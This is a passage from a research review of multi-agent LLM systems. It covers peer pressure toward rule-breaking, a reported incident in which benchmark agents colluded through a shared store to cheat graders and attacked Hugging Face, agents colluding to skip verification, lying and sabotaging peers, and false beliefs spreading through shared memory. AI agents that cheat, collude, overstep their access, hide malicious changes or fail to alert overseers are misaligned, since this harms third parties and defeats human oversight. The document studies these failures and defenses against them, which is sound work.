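Laurmaa treats this as evidence that the agent's own account can miss the influence of its peers. But the explanations may have been partly accurate. A claim that a folder is now open to everyone becomes more believable when eight colleagues who had been avoiding it then go in. The agent could have been acting on the supposed permission and treating its colleagues' behaviour as evidence for it. Also, 44% of runs ended in a violation when nobody reversed, so about three in five of the violations with four reversals would probably have happened without peer influence. An investigator reading the log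 of a single run couldn't tell whether its violation was one of them.

### Why the results differ

The two experiments differ in the number of peers (one in Zhang's, up to eight in Check Point's main series), but that can't fully explain their different results. In Check Point's test, a single reversal raised violations by 15 percentage points. The same increase in Zhang's experiment would have produced about five edits in Sol's 33 runs with a peer report, but there were none.

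The baseline probably matters more. Check Point deliberately created an undecided agent, whereas Zhang's agents never edited the test in 46 control runs. A small push can tip an agent that is close to breaking a rule and have no visible effect on one that is far from it. Odds make it easier to compare the two. If p is the probability of a violation, then

odds = p / (1 − p)

One reversal raised Check Point's violation rate from 33% to 48%, which multiplies the odds by about 1.9. The same multiplication would raise a 1% violation rate to only about 1.9%, and 33 runs at that rate would usually contain no violations. Eight reversals multiplied the odds by about 62, which would raise a 1% rate to 39%. The effect might not carry over this way to a different model and task, but the calculation shows that the two results are compatible. It also suggests that Zhang's experiment provides little evidence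 about what would happen if eight peers reported editing the test.

The prompts may have contributed too. Zhang's strict prompt explicitly ruled out precedent, and Laurmaa describes no similar instruction. Agent-22 was also a stranger, described in a second-hand report that arrived before the work began. Check Point's agent, by contrast, watched its teammates over several turns and had begun to rely on them. In one run it defended its compliance by posting that "all agents confirm restriction is explicit". It lost that evidence for the rule when the group reversed, and it opened the folder on its next turn.

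Zhang didn't test arguments, and results from one unnamed model aren't enough to conclude that they always backfire. Seoul Shinmun's *승인은 나중에 받자” 부추기자…AI 에이전트, 기밀정보 무단 공개* (2026) reports on a study by researchers at NYU Abu Dhabi, McGill and other institutions, who gave six models 3,360 tasks in total in simulated workplaces. The pressures included a peer's advice to skip a safety procedure, memories of past exceptions and a boss's order to act now and get approval later. Agents disclosed confidential information without authorization in 16.5% of cases with none of these pressures, 60.1% with two combined and 50.3% with all three. Adding another source of pressure therefore doesn't always make agents less safe, but these figures don't isolate the peer's advice, so they don't show whether persuasion by a colleague helps or hurts.

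The choice of model also matters. TechRadar's *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts* describes a test in which a forum of 24 agents demanded a secret token in exchange for help. GPT-6.1-Sol refused every request in 50 trials, while some cheaper models handed over the token.

### When nobody scripts the messages

Zhang also ran 42 teams of three agents that wrote all the peer messages themselves. Half the teams were three copies of Sol, and half had one agent from each model. The members shared a code repository and a message board.

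Usually, one agent posted a diagnosis citing a specific line of code, and the others opened the file and checked it before agreeing or changing course. Zhang calls this the dominant sequence but gives no rate. Mixed teams identified the contradiction in 19 of 21 runs, and all-Sol teams in 14 of 21. The agents also posted 22 messages telling their peers what not to do. In the mixed teams, Fable often posted these messages and escalated the problem after Sol made the first diagnosis.

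This is encouraging, but it concerns the easiest kind of claim to check. An agent can check a colleague's diagnosis by reading the code in the shared repository. The repository doesn't record who may edit the tests, so an agent has no obvious way to check a claim of permission. Zhang also didn't plant any messages that argued for editing the test, and lists this as future work.

Agents were much less careful in an experiment where following the rule lost them points. Rzeczpospolita's *Boty wchodzą ze sobą w zmowę* describes *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction*, a study by researchers at Stanford and Georgia Tech. Pairs of agents worked through ten tasks and judged each other's results, earning a shared bonus for each correct verdict. The rules allowed them to accept a partner's work only after seeing the complete log, but the logs averaged 5,289 characters and an agent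 could send at most 1,000 per turn. The work was correct 85% to 94% of the time, so following the rule meant rejecting mostly correct answers and losing the bonus.

Across ten models, the pairs colluded in 94% of the sequences, and 66% of all rounds ended with both agents breaking the rule. How they came to break it differed by model. With GPT-5.6-Luna, one agent usually accepted work without the log and earned the bonus, and the other then followed its example by lowering its own standard. Gemini-3.7-Flash agents usually negotiated openly. With Claude Opus 4.6, both agents most often dropped the rule independently, without discussing it.

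The Claude pairs show why it is risky to infer influence when several agents break the same rule. The agents in each pair had the same instructions and incentive, which could lead them to the same decision even if neither had seen what the other was doing. When an agent does follow its partner, it may be responding partly to the partner's bonus, which shows that breaking the rule pays.

### The Hugging Face incident

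The same problem makes it hard to interpret the largest known case of unscripted peer influence. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, and intended to isolate them from each other. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as specified. Some of these agents found they could leave each other messages in a shared software store and used it to work together on ways to cheat. The effort grew into an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

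Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated at OpenAI for six days. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

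Some agents acquired considerable operational authority even though nobody had put them in charge. One agent issued hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. The agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work on to others. Of 30 agents METR sampled at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to this coordinator.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One acknowledged this in its reasoning but carried on because "task impossible, peers doing it". Laurmaa cites this line as a motivation for Check Point's experiment, but a single example doesn't show how common the reasoning was.

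METR had AI agents tag the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several tags for each. Of these, 97 wanted information about the program that they believed would grade their work. Another agent's assignment or a division of labour was part of the reason for 25, and 21 wanted to help peers or the group. No tag covered joining simply because others had, and METR didn't have time to check the tagging closely. Still, most agents seem to have had a reason of their own to join.

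Of 533 agents active on the board before the attack, over 90% joined in. Participation rose quickly from about 20% after one agent confirmed a way into Hugging Face's systems. This timing is consistent with contagion, but the announcement also gave a promising route to any agent that had been looking for a way to cheat. Such an agent might have taken it even if no peer had gone first.

Anderson, of the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already exploring ways to cheat, so their peers' behaviour may have helped them justify something they were inclined to do anyway. In Check Point's terms, these agents started with a high baseline. Anderson also reports OpenAI's view that training models to work as subagents under an orchestrator helped make them defer to one another. If so, the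 agents may have applied a habit that is useful under a legitimate coordinator to peers who had no such authority.

Direct persuasion worked at least some of the time. The group needed volunteers for risky experiments that could wreck a volunteer's own task, and coordinators appointed recruiters to find them. One agent promised to take part and then tried to delay. A peer urged it to honour the commitment, arguing that its own score was already lost and that the results could save hundreds of others. The agent noted its reluctance to throw away its remaining budget, but decided to go ahead. (METR couldn't confirm that it followed through.)

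This seems to conflict with Check Point's finding that arguments backfire, but the agent was being asked to give up its own chance of success, not to break a rule it was still trying to follow. METR also chose the case as an example and does not report how often such appeals worked.

### Objections and silence

Agents sometimes restrained each other, and they developed shared conventions for asking others to wait and for vetoing plans. One agent found access to an email account and considered writing to the owner of a private dataset. It asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent objected that the email would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first dropped the idea. The agent that objected was probably taking part in the attack, which was a larger violation than the email. A different agent concluded that a colleague's activity was malicious and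 stayed out of the attack. METR found that ethical concerns only rarely limited what agents did.

The same conventions let agents treat silence from other agents as permission, even though those agents had no right to approve the action. One agent posted a high-stakes proposal, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it and went ahead when nobody replied. Another had obtained credentials for a cloud service and, in METR's paraphrase, reasoned that the board had placed no hold on them and that it was free to see what they could access. Some agents later began to sign their messages cryptographically, but at least one acted on a signed message without verifying the signature.

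A model reviewing the incident made a similar mistake. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, including one in which an agent had disguised a malicious code change as routine diagnostics. When the researchers asked for a second review, Sol suggested that the first may have overstated the problem, partly because the agent had approval from the other agents on the board.

METR's search of all its transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting humans, and none that tried. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no way to do it. By contrast, Zhang cites a case study by Paglieri and colleagues on large research swarms, where exploitative strategies can spread through shared infrastructure while other agents independently start whistleblowing and enforcing norms.

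A clear way to report a problem may help, but it isn't enough for every model. Zhang's agents had "escalate to human" on their list of permitted actions, and under the strict prompt Claude Fable 5.1 used it in all 53 of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack, used it in 10 of 53.

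## How well agents tell reliable peers from unreliable ones

In Zhang's unscripted teams, an agent could check a colleague's diagnosis by opening the code, but agents often can't check what they are told. If the payments agent has no access to receipts, it has only the intake agent's word that the taxi fare was $100 and must estimate how likely that is to be true. Trust in this sense is a judgement about whether a claim is true, rather than whether an action is permitted. An agent that misjudges its sources can pay the wrong amount even when the manager really has approved the payment.

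### One scout that lies

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment on how well an agent tells reliable peers from unreliable ones. In each run, a listener made ten to fifteen decisions about conditions it couldn't observe, such as which route to take. Its only information came from four scripted peers, called scouts, whose reports partly overlapped. One scout lied at a fixed rate about things that mattered to the decision. Nobody warned the listener that a source might be unreliable.

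The overlap can expose the liar. In an invented example, traffic moves at 50 km/h on the north road and 40 km/h on the south road, and scout D lies about the north road.

| Scout | North road | South road |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | no report |
| B | 50 | 40 |
| C | no report | 40 |
| D | 10 | 40 |

Anthropic used two simple rules as baselines. "Trust everyone" averages all the reports, so here it puts the north road at about 37 km/h and wrongly picks the south road. "Learn who lies" drops the liar's reports as soon as they contradict those of two other scouts. A and B both contradict D, so this rule ignores D and picks the north road. If only B and D report on the north road next time and they disagree again, that alone doesn't show which of them is wrong, but a listener that remembers the first round will believe B.

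The models chose worse routes as the liar lied more often. Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 85% correct, while the Sonnet models fell to as low as 62%. Newer models closed more of the gap between the two baselines, and the models ranked in the same order in every scenario. Anthropic concludes that all its models understand in the abstract that sources have their own incentives, but don't reliably act on this unprompted. It doesn't report how much a one-line warning would have helped.

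The task was easier for the listener in some ways, because three of the four scouts were honest and those three made no mistakes. The method also works only if A and B looked at the road separately, because two scouts that copied the same false report would make an honest one look like the liar.

### One member who knows better

In Anthropic's second experiment, agents had to believe a colleague whose information nobody else could confirm. Groups of four discussed two options, such as two job candidates or two properties, and then voted. The facts all four knew favoured the worse option, but facts known only to individual members should have led the group to the better one. Psychologists call this a hidden profile.

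Groups of Mythos 5 agents gave the better option a majority in about 85% of 400 runs. Groups of the other models did so in only 17% to 36% of runs, although a single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly. Four agents voting at random would give the better option at least three votes in 31% of runs, so the other models' groups did about as badly as random voting, or worse.

Distrust is only one possible cause. An agent may never mention its private fact, or may mention it once and drop it when the others seem to agree with each other. The vote doesn't distinguish these cases from those in which the group hears the fact and dismisses it.

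Still, the experiment shows why a general increase in suspicion could backfire, even though it would have protected the listener from scout D. Suppose the shared facts make candidate X three times as likely as candidate Y to be the better hire, and one agent reports that its private information favours Y. If the listener thinks this agent is right 90% of the time, the report multiplies the odds for Y by 9 (0.9 / 0.1). The odds move from 1:3 to 9:3, and Y becomes the better bet at 75%. If a more suspicious listener puts the agent's reliability at 70%, the report multiplies the odds by only 2.3. Y then reaches only 44%, and the listener stays with X, the wrong candidate.

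Anthropic compares this to turning a dial, where fixing one problem makes the other worse. It argues this about the two tasks, but didn't report an experiment that made the same model more or less suspicious and measured the effect on both. The trade-off also isn't absolute. Mythos 5 did best in the hidden-profile task and held up well against the lying scout, which we wouldn't expect from a model that was merely more suspicious or more open. Agents can use the evidence to tell the two situations apart, because two scouts contradicted D's claim, whereas nobody in the hiring group had evidence against the private fact. An agent that doubts contradicted claims and investigates unconfirmed ones could do well at both tasks.

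Putting one agent in charge made little difference in an Anthropic trial where swarms of agents spent 12 hours building a fantasy game. One prompt named an agent CEO and told the others to take assignments from it, a second prescribed the types of team to form, and a third just told the agents to form teams and work together. The games were bad under all three prompts, and the choice of model affected coordination much more than the prompt did. In swarms of 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 proposed code changes and closed few of them, while newer models closed most of theirs. Anthropic doesn't report whether agents believed the CEO's factual claims more readily than anyone else's, so the trial is better evidence about organising work than about trust.

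### Keeping a record of each sender

People often judge a source by its record, and software can keep one for agents. Researchers built such systems long before LLMs. The beta reputation system, which Jøsang and Ismail published in 2002, is one of the simplest. It starts with a good count g and a bad count b, both zero. After each round, the receiver adds p new positive observations and n new negative ones, and shrinks the old counts by a forgetting factor γ between 0 and 1:

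g ← γg + p

b ← γb + n

trust = (g + 1) / (g + b + 2)

A new sender's score starts at 0.5 because of the extra 1 and 2. With γ = 0.9, eight accurate reports in a row raise the score to 0.87, and one false report then cuts it to 0.75.

A moving average is even simpler. The receiver gives the latest behaviour a score z between 0 and 1 and blends it with the old trust score τ:

τ(new) = λτ + (1 − λ)z

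A high λ protects an old reputation, and a low λ makes the latest behaviour count for more.

Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, tested both kinds of update in a series of negotiations. Five LLM agents bargained over a package of five issues, and a deal needed four votes. One agent wanted no deal and had to hide this behind plausible objections. After each negotiation, the agents assessed each other and carried only their trust scores into the next one.

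They identified the saboteur within a few games, and the beta system did so reliably in every condition. But this did not significantly increase the number of deals unless the prompt also explained how to use the scores. With such guidance, agreement rose by up to 23 percentage points. Sarker and colleagues define the loss from failing to use trust well as

trust–agreement gap = (best agreement rate the same model could reach with the same scores) − (rate it actually reaches)

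Nobody can try every possible instruction, so any instruction that does better sets a lower bound on the gap. Agreement is an imperfect goal because an agent can accept a deal worth less than its own minimum, which makes the deal invalid. In baseline games without trust scores, GPT-5.4-Mini with reasoning off reached a deal 99.5% of the time, but the deal was invalid in about two-thirds of games.

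This suggests that adding "intake agent: 0.75" to the payments agent's context may have little effect. The developer would also need to tell the agent how to use the score, such as by checking the receipt whenever the score is below 0.9.

### Scoring the message itself

A sender's track record can't help judge its first message, or show which message from a generally good sender is bad. In *To trust or not to trust*, He, Dai and colleagues (2025) score each message as it arrives, using the attention heads of a model that reads it. Attention heads are components that set how much weight the model gives to each earlier piece of text.

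1. Llama 3.1 8B reads the task, the earlier messages and the new message.
2. For each head in each layer, the software records the attention weights α from the last token (a word or part of a word) to the n tokens of the message, and takes their geometric mean, (α₁ × α₂ × … × αₙ)^(1/n).
3. It averages these values over the model's layers, which leaves 32 numbers, one for each head position.
4. Six small statistical classifiers turn the 32 numbers into six probabilities: that the message is factually wrong, illogical, irrelevant, biased, unclear or badly written.
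5. If any probability exceeds its threshold, the system drops the message.

The researchers trained the classifiers on more than 20,000 messages, in which each bad message had exactly one of the six faults. When they attacked teams of four to six agents, the method caught 77% to 90% of the malicious messages, depending on the attack, the task and how the team was arranged. An LLM asked to rate the messages in words caught only 50% to 68%.

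In fully connected teams answering physics questions, one attack altered messages to make the team refuse its task. It succeeded 94.6% of the time without the filter and 23.5% with it. With no attack and no filter, the same teams got 39.6% of the questions wrong. Three other attacks, which planted mistakes, raised the error rate to between 64% and 75%. The filter lowered it to between 47% and 49%, removing most of the added errors. The filter also reduces accuracy when nobody is attacking. He et al. report a loss of less than 2 points, but their results show losses of up to 4.1 points, on programming tasks.

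Of the six dimensions the method judges, factual accuracy matters most here, and the method judges it worst. With a single threshold, the fact classifier wrongly flagged 33% of messages that had no factual violation, compared with 2% to 10% for the other five classifiers. The method therefore sends doubtful cases to a second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which can search the web. A search may settle a physics question, but it can't show whether an employee's taxi cost $100 or $10. Attention patterns seem better for detecting odd messages than false ones, and a message that gives a false fare can still be clear, relevant and well written.

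### A good record before one costly lie

He and colleagues also keep a record for each agent and remove it if the system flags more than 80% of its messages over its last 20 queries. In their tests, this caught every attacker and no honest agents, but those attackers misbehaved persistently. At the method's usual error rates, an agent that told one lie in 20 messages would have two or three messages flagged, far too few for removal. The researchers argue that the message filter and the record would catch attackers that build trust before they strike, but they didn't test any.

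The beta score has a similar weakness, because it counts reports without considering what is at stake. With γ = 0.9, an intake agent that has reported 99 small fares correctly has a score of about 0.92. It has the same score when it reports a $50,000 invoice. A receiver can correct for this by checking a claim whenever

(1 − trust) × amount at stake > cost of checking

At a score of 0.92, the expected loss from not checking is about $8 for the $100 taxi and over $4,000 for the invoice. If a check costs $10, the agent should check only the invoice. This calculation underestimates the risk from a deliberate liar, because an agent that waits for the largest payment before lying is much less reliable at that moment than on average.

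In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when a trusted peer suddenly fails. Before the model sees a new question, their system shows it how four peers answered five earlier questions and has it write a summary of how reliable each peer is. The model then sees the new question, the peers' answers and its own summary. In the adversarial version, one peer had always been right and the other three always wrong. DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash named the reliable peer at least 85% of the time.

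In the "flip" test, the researchers made the trusted peer answer wrongly and a previously unreliable one answer correctly. The table shows accuracy on 90 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. For these results, models saw the peers' answers but not their reasoning, and wrote the summary in their own words.

| Model | Alone | Peers' answers, no record | With record, trusted peer right | With record, trusted peer wrong |
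|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.6% | 84.4% | 96.7% | 46.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80.0% | 83.3% | 92.2% | 52.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 80.0% | 84.4% | 85.6% | 81.1% |

Gemini did far worse with a misleading track record than with no peers. Compared with seeing peers' answers without a record, it gained 12 points when the record was a good guide and lost 38 when it was misleading. If all mistakes are equally harmful, the record helps overall as long as the trusted peer is wrong less than about a quarter of the time. But an attacker would save the wrong answer for a question where a mistake would do much more harm.

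Zhou and colleagues suggest that GPT-5-mini held up because it is better at checking answers for itself. That may be so, but in this version it had barely used the record in the first place, getting only one more question right out of 90 with it. In another version, where it also saw the peers' reasoning and had to name the most reliable peer, it gained 5.6 points from the record and lost 6.7 in the flip test.

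Models do somewhat better when they work out their own answer before weighing their peers' answers. On a harder science test with only 40 questions, Gemini's accuracy when all four peers were wrong rose from 35% to 55% with this step. It had scored 90% without peers.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built *MiniRep* for debates in which ten agents answer the same question. The system evaluates each agent's current answer as well as its record. In their example, seven honest agents correctly find the centre of a circle, while three dishonest agents with excellent records all submit the same wrong point. If votes count in proportion to past performance, the three can win. For instance, with weights of 0.95 for each dishonest agent and 0.40 for each honest one, the wrong answer wins by 2.85 to 2.80.

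MiniRep lowers an agent's weight if its current answer looks poor or suspicious, however good its record. It checks how far the answers agree, uses a small language model to judge whether each one seems correct, and limits the combined weight of agents that run on the same model. On competition mathematics, it averaged 62% accuracy under attack, against 54% for the best alternative. But it did much less to stop agents that built a reputation before attacking. In eight such tests on programming tasks, it beat the best alternative five times, tied twice and lost once. Its wins were by 1 to 3 points on 100 tasks, a difference of only a few answers. Without attackers, a plain equal vote was the best alternative to MiniRep on three of the four measures, ahead of every older reputation system, so weighting agents by past performance may not help even when all of them are honest.

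### New senders and honest mistakes

An agent that has just joined has no record, so the system has to assign it a starting score. The beta system uses 0.5. Sarker and colleagues also tested a checklist of five behaviours, with default values for agents that have done too little to judge. If the five behaviours carry equal weight, an agent that gets every default scores 0.7 for that game. A saboteur could get the same score if the game ends before it has a chance to block anything. Any generous starting score also helps an agent with a bad record if it can return under a new name. The negotiation and debate experiments avoid this by giving every agent a permanent identity.

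An agent might judge a newcomer by other agents' reports. *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026) combines such reports with the receiver's own experience of a peer, in a weighted average designed to keep second-hand reports from overwhelming direct observation. But the receiver has no experience of a true newcomer, so the result depends on whether the reports are honest. *Σ-Mem* (2026), a system that remembers how reliable each agent has been, traces this approach back to older trust models such as FIRE, which could also use an agent's role and certified references.

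Short records can help, at least in easy cases. In Zhou and colleagues' adversarial tests, a record of two past rounds raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 83.3% to as much as 88.9%. But those peers were always right or always wrong, so two answers revealed almost everything about their reliability. Real agents are harder to tell apart. An agent that is right 70% of the time has about a one-in-six chance of getting five reports in a row right, which would make it look perfectly reliable.

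The same problem affects honest agents that make mistakes. The "learn who lies" rule works well when honest scouts never err. If each honest scout were wrong 5% of the time, and two others contradicted every error, a rule that permanently excluded scouts would remove any given honest scout in 46% of twelve-decision runs. Records helped less consistently when Zhou and colleagues used peers that differed in ability but all tried to answer correctly. GPT-5.2 scored 85.6% on MMLU-Pro without records, and 83.3% or 86.7% with them, depending on how it wrote its summary.

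In a negotiation, an honest agent can look like a saboteur. Sarker and colleagues included hard bargainers, which wanted a deal but held out for better terms. Their votes against a proposal look much like the saboteur's, and the checklist marks agents down for rejecting deals that the rest of the group accepts. MiniRep also rewards agreement with others. Both methods could penalise the one member of a hidden-profile group who has the decisive fact, and the penalty would carry over to the next decision.

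A forgetting factor lets honest agents regain trust after a mistake. In the earlier example, one false report cut the sender's score from 0.87 to 0.75, and eight further accurate reports would restore it to 0.86. The score would recover just as quickly if the sender had lied.

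## How a peer's claim becomes shared state

A trust score helps only if the receiver knows whose claim it is reading. Agents that share a memory often don't know, because one agent may save a sentence that another reads weeks later with no sign of who wrote it or why. A false approval can therefore reach a payments agent through two other agents without any of them lying.

### Write, retrieve, restate, act

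Suppose the intake agent reads an expense form with "submitted" in its status field, guesses that the manager has approved it, and saves a note to the company's shared memory. A reporting agent later finds the note while preparing a monthly summary, and the payments agent works from that summary.

| Step | What happens | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Write | The intake agent saves "Taxi, $100, approved" | The source (a field containing "submitted") and the doubt (the agent was guessing) |
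| Retrieve | The reporting agent searches for March expenses and gets this line back | The author and the date, unless the store returns them along with the text |
| Restate | The reporting agent writes "All March taxi expenses have approval" | The link to the original note, since the claim now has a new author and a newer date |
| Act | The payments agent reads the summary and sends $100 | Any sign that the approval was in doubt, since the ledger now shows a completed payment |

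Restating is especially harmful because it makes one source look like two. Suppose the payments agent starts at even odds of approval and thinks each source is right 80% of the time. If it finds both the note and the summary and treats them as independent, the odds become 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. But the summary only repeats the note, so the correct probability is 80%. To notice this, the agent would need the claim's lineage, the chain of copying that links it to its original source. Without the lineage, the agent also can't use the intake agent's poor record to discount the claim, because the claim appears under the reporting agent's name.

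A message disappears from an agent's context when the session ends, but a saved note stays until someone deletes or replaces it. Even if the company retrained the intake agent or shut it down, the next agent to search for taxi expenses would still find "approved" in the note.

### Whether discussion catches the error

Agents might catch a false claim if they discuss it before one of them saves it. Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, using teams in which no agent tried to deceive. They gave none, one, two or all three copies of a model a passage supporting a wrong answer, then had the copies debate the question for up to five rounds. The questions covered common sense, general knowledge and moral judgement. Reading such a passage lowered the accuracy of an agent working alone by 12 to 43 percentage points.

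The researchers compared each debate with a majority vote among three copies that had read the same passages but never communicated. Without this baseline, a debate with one misinformed agent can look robust merely because the other two never saw the misleading passage. With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than the vote, and on moral questions it was 7 to 12 points worse. The misinformed agent sometimes persuaded other agents that would otherwise have outvoted it.

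When two or all three agents had read the false passage, debate did better than the vote by up to 24 points. GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B benefited consistently, while Llama 3.3 70B gained on some tasks but did worse than the vote on common-sense questions. Debate therefore helped most when a vote would have failed, and voting did at least as well when most agents were well informed.

Misinformed agents had more influence than uninformed ones mainly because they disagreed more often. When an uninformed agent disagreed with a misinformed one, it switched to that agent's answer no more often than when it disagreed with another uninformed agent. Becker and colleagues used only passages that two LLM judges had confirmed as misleading, so the misinformation in these debates was more effective than average.

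### What remains in a summary

Agents that discuss a question rarely save the whole conversation. Xu, An and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*, tested what happens when an agent keeps only a summary. They gave 13 models 4,838 multiple-choice questions. Each model first answered alone, then read a conversation in which other agents argued for the same wrong answer. It then answered again, either immediately or in a new conversation where its only memory of the discussion was a short summary of the conclusions.

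The table shows error rates for five of the models, in the version where the other agents had no assigned roles.

| Model | Alone | Right after the discussion | Later, from a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 17.6% | 36.0% | 13.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 20.5% | 28.7% | 24.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.8% | 50.4% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 25.5% | 68.9% | 57.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.6% | 70.3% | 88.0% |

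Some of these errors are questions the model would have got wrong anyway. To isolate the group's influence, Xu and colleagues calculate a reality shift rate:

σ = (questions right alone but wrong after the discussion) / (questions right alone)

For Qwen3-235B, σ was 67% right after the discussion and 48% with the summary. For GPT-5, it fell from 27% to 3%.

The summary weakened the false belief in 12 of the 13 models, but only GPT-5 returned to its original error rate or better. Summaries may help strong models by removing social pressure and letting them rely on what they already know. For Llama 3.1 8B, the summary made things worse, perhaps because it also removed the weak arguments that might have raised suspicion.

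Xu and colleagues also tested groups with assigned roles, such as an agent that poses as an expert. Right after the discussion, these groups misled most models even more. These groups' results from summaries are less reliable, because the published figures conflict for several models. If GPT-5's shift rate were under 2%, as reported, its error rate could be at most about 19%, but the paper reports 39%.

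### When everyone searches the same store

Those models could often fall back on their own knowledge, which doesn't help with a claim about something new. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, used 540 invented claims, each stating that some made-up thing belongs to a category. One agent, the fabricator, promoted the claim by sending messages and publishing articles on a simulated web. Five honest agents then went through ten rounds of the same cycle:

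1. Search the web for the claim and read the top three results.
2. Read other agents' messages and its own memory, then accept the claim, reject it or declare itself uncertain.
3. Rewrite its private memory as a summary of what it has read and concluded.
4. If it accepted the claim, publish an article supporting it, which any agent can find in the next round.

When Yu and colleagues asked the models about the claims in isolation, the models accepted at most 9.1% of them. After ten rounds, the average share of honest agents that accepted a claim was 35% for Claude Sonnet 5, 40% for Claude Opus 5, 50% for GPT-5.5, 88% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 94.5% for Qwen3-32B. The honest agents usually agreed with each other. For example, all five Sonnet agents accepted the claim in 32% of cases, only slightly below their 35% average.

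A shared store can therefore remove the protection that a majority gave in Becker and colleagues' debates, where two agents that had not read a false passage could outvote one that had. Here, the search tool could show the fabricator's article to every agent, so there might be no majority left that had not read it. This would also explain why changing which agents could message each other had little effect on the final acceptance rate for most models.

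Accepting these claims was sometimes reasonable. The background pages never mentioned the invented things, so the agents could find articles supporting a claim but none that directly contradicted it. A person who reads about a new product might also believe it exists. But the four Qwen models also accepted 82% of the claims the researchers had designed to be impossible, and 72% of the mathematical ones.

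### Why a claim outlasts its author

Yu and colleagues also removed the fabricator after the fifth round, leaving its articles and the other agents' memories in place. Over the next five rounds, acceptance changed by less than one percentage point at every level of plausibility. They tested this only on two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Acceptance had largely levelled off by the fifth round, and keeping the fabricator active for the remaining rounds would have raised it by at most 2.6 points.

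Acceptance of the claim stayed high even in runs where honest agents never published anything. The fabricator's own articles and the agents' memories of the claim seem to have been enough to keep it high. Honest agents that republished the claim in other runs didn't choose to spread it, because the experiment's rules made every agent that accepted it publish an article.

Corrections reduced acceptance of the claim but didn't eliminate it. With Qwen3-8B, adding articles that refuted the claim lowered acceptance from 84% to 57%. Sending a correction directly to every honest agent lowered it to 28%.

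*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) gave agents more choice about what to save. It defines a mind virus as an idea or goal that leads the agents that adopt it to pass it on. Six coding agents shared a project, and each could save notes in a file called MEMORY.md, which survived when the agent's context was wiped. The researchers gave one agent a belief and a drive to spread it. They took away all its tools except direct messages, so the belief could enter the shared files only if another agent wrote it there.

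At the end of each run, the researchers warned the agents that their context was about to disappear and gave them one more turn to write to memory. An LLM judge then counted an agent as infected if its memory file clearly advocated the belief. In one run, a Claude Haiku 4.5 agent that had adopted a love of whales asked its colleagues how the subject resonated with them. They joined in, started a "cetacean acoustic preservation project" and recorded it in their memories. An agent that opened such a file after a wipe would find the whale project among its own notes, with little to indicate that the idea came from a colleague.

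Benign ideas spread among agents running on every model tested, although agents running on DeepSeek V3.2 adopted one without writing it to memory. The harmful idea that AI should dominate humans spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and a Qwen 3.5 model, but not among those running on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Spread was much weaker when the first agent could message only one colleague, which then had to convince the rest.

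To help these ideas spread, the researchers had another model rewrite the starting prompts over several generations and kept the versions that spread best. They found that a brief warning made agents nearly immune, and concluded that the risk is real but currently limited. The experiment shows that agents sometimes save a peer's idea voluntarily, but it doesn't show how often ordinary messages lead them to do so.

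### A warning that didn't stay attached

An agent can recognise that something is dangerous and still save it without the warning. Inc. Russia describes an experiment by the US company Emergence AI with eight simulated towns, each with ten agents that had long-term memories. Most towns ran for 16 days. Seven towns each used a single model, and the eighth used several.

Between the fourth and seventh days, the researchers sent the agents a link to a malicious page, first from an unknown sender and then apparently from another resident. They later put malicious instructions directly in a message. In all seven remaining towns (the town of Grok 4.3 agents had already collapsed), agents recognised the threat and warned the others. But some kept interacting with the malicious content, and in several cases agents saved it in long-term memory as useful technical information. One agent tried the link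 again about 46 hours after the attack had ended. Techno-Science points out that someone checking immediately after the attack could have concluded that the problem was over.

On the tenth day, every agent received a forged memo from the town's administrator about a planned law that would shut down advanced AI systems, including their own world. No town's agents verified it before they began to act. The Gemini town passed a law to preserve its heritage within 78 minutes, and over the next five days it approved several constitutional amendments, including one that abolished the central bank. In the DeepSeek town, some agents checked the memo and published a refutation after two hours and 45 minutes, but the false version kept circulating. The Claude agents took two days to refute it publicly.

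The memo's apparent author had more standing than a peer, and the researchers had built the towns to expose weaknesses. Each model had only one town, so the differences between models could be due to chance. Still, the Gemini town's response shows why deleting a false claim may not be enough. The laws it passed became part of the shared state, and refuting the memo would not repeal them.

### When a record turns into permission

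A false record is especially dangerous if other agents use it to decide what they are allowed to do. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) studied how this happens without an attacker. The error is "endogenous" because it comes from inside the system, and "laundering" is when the false record makes an unauthorized action look legitimate.

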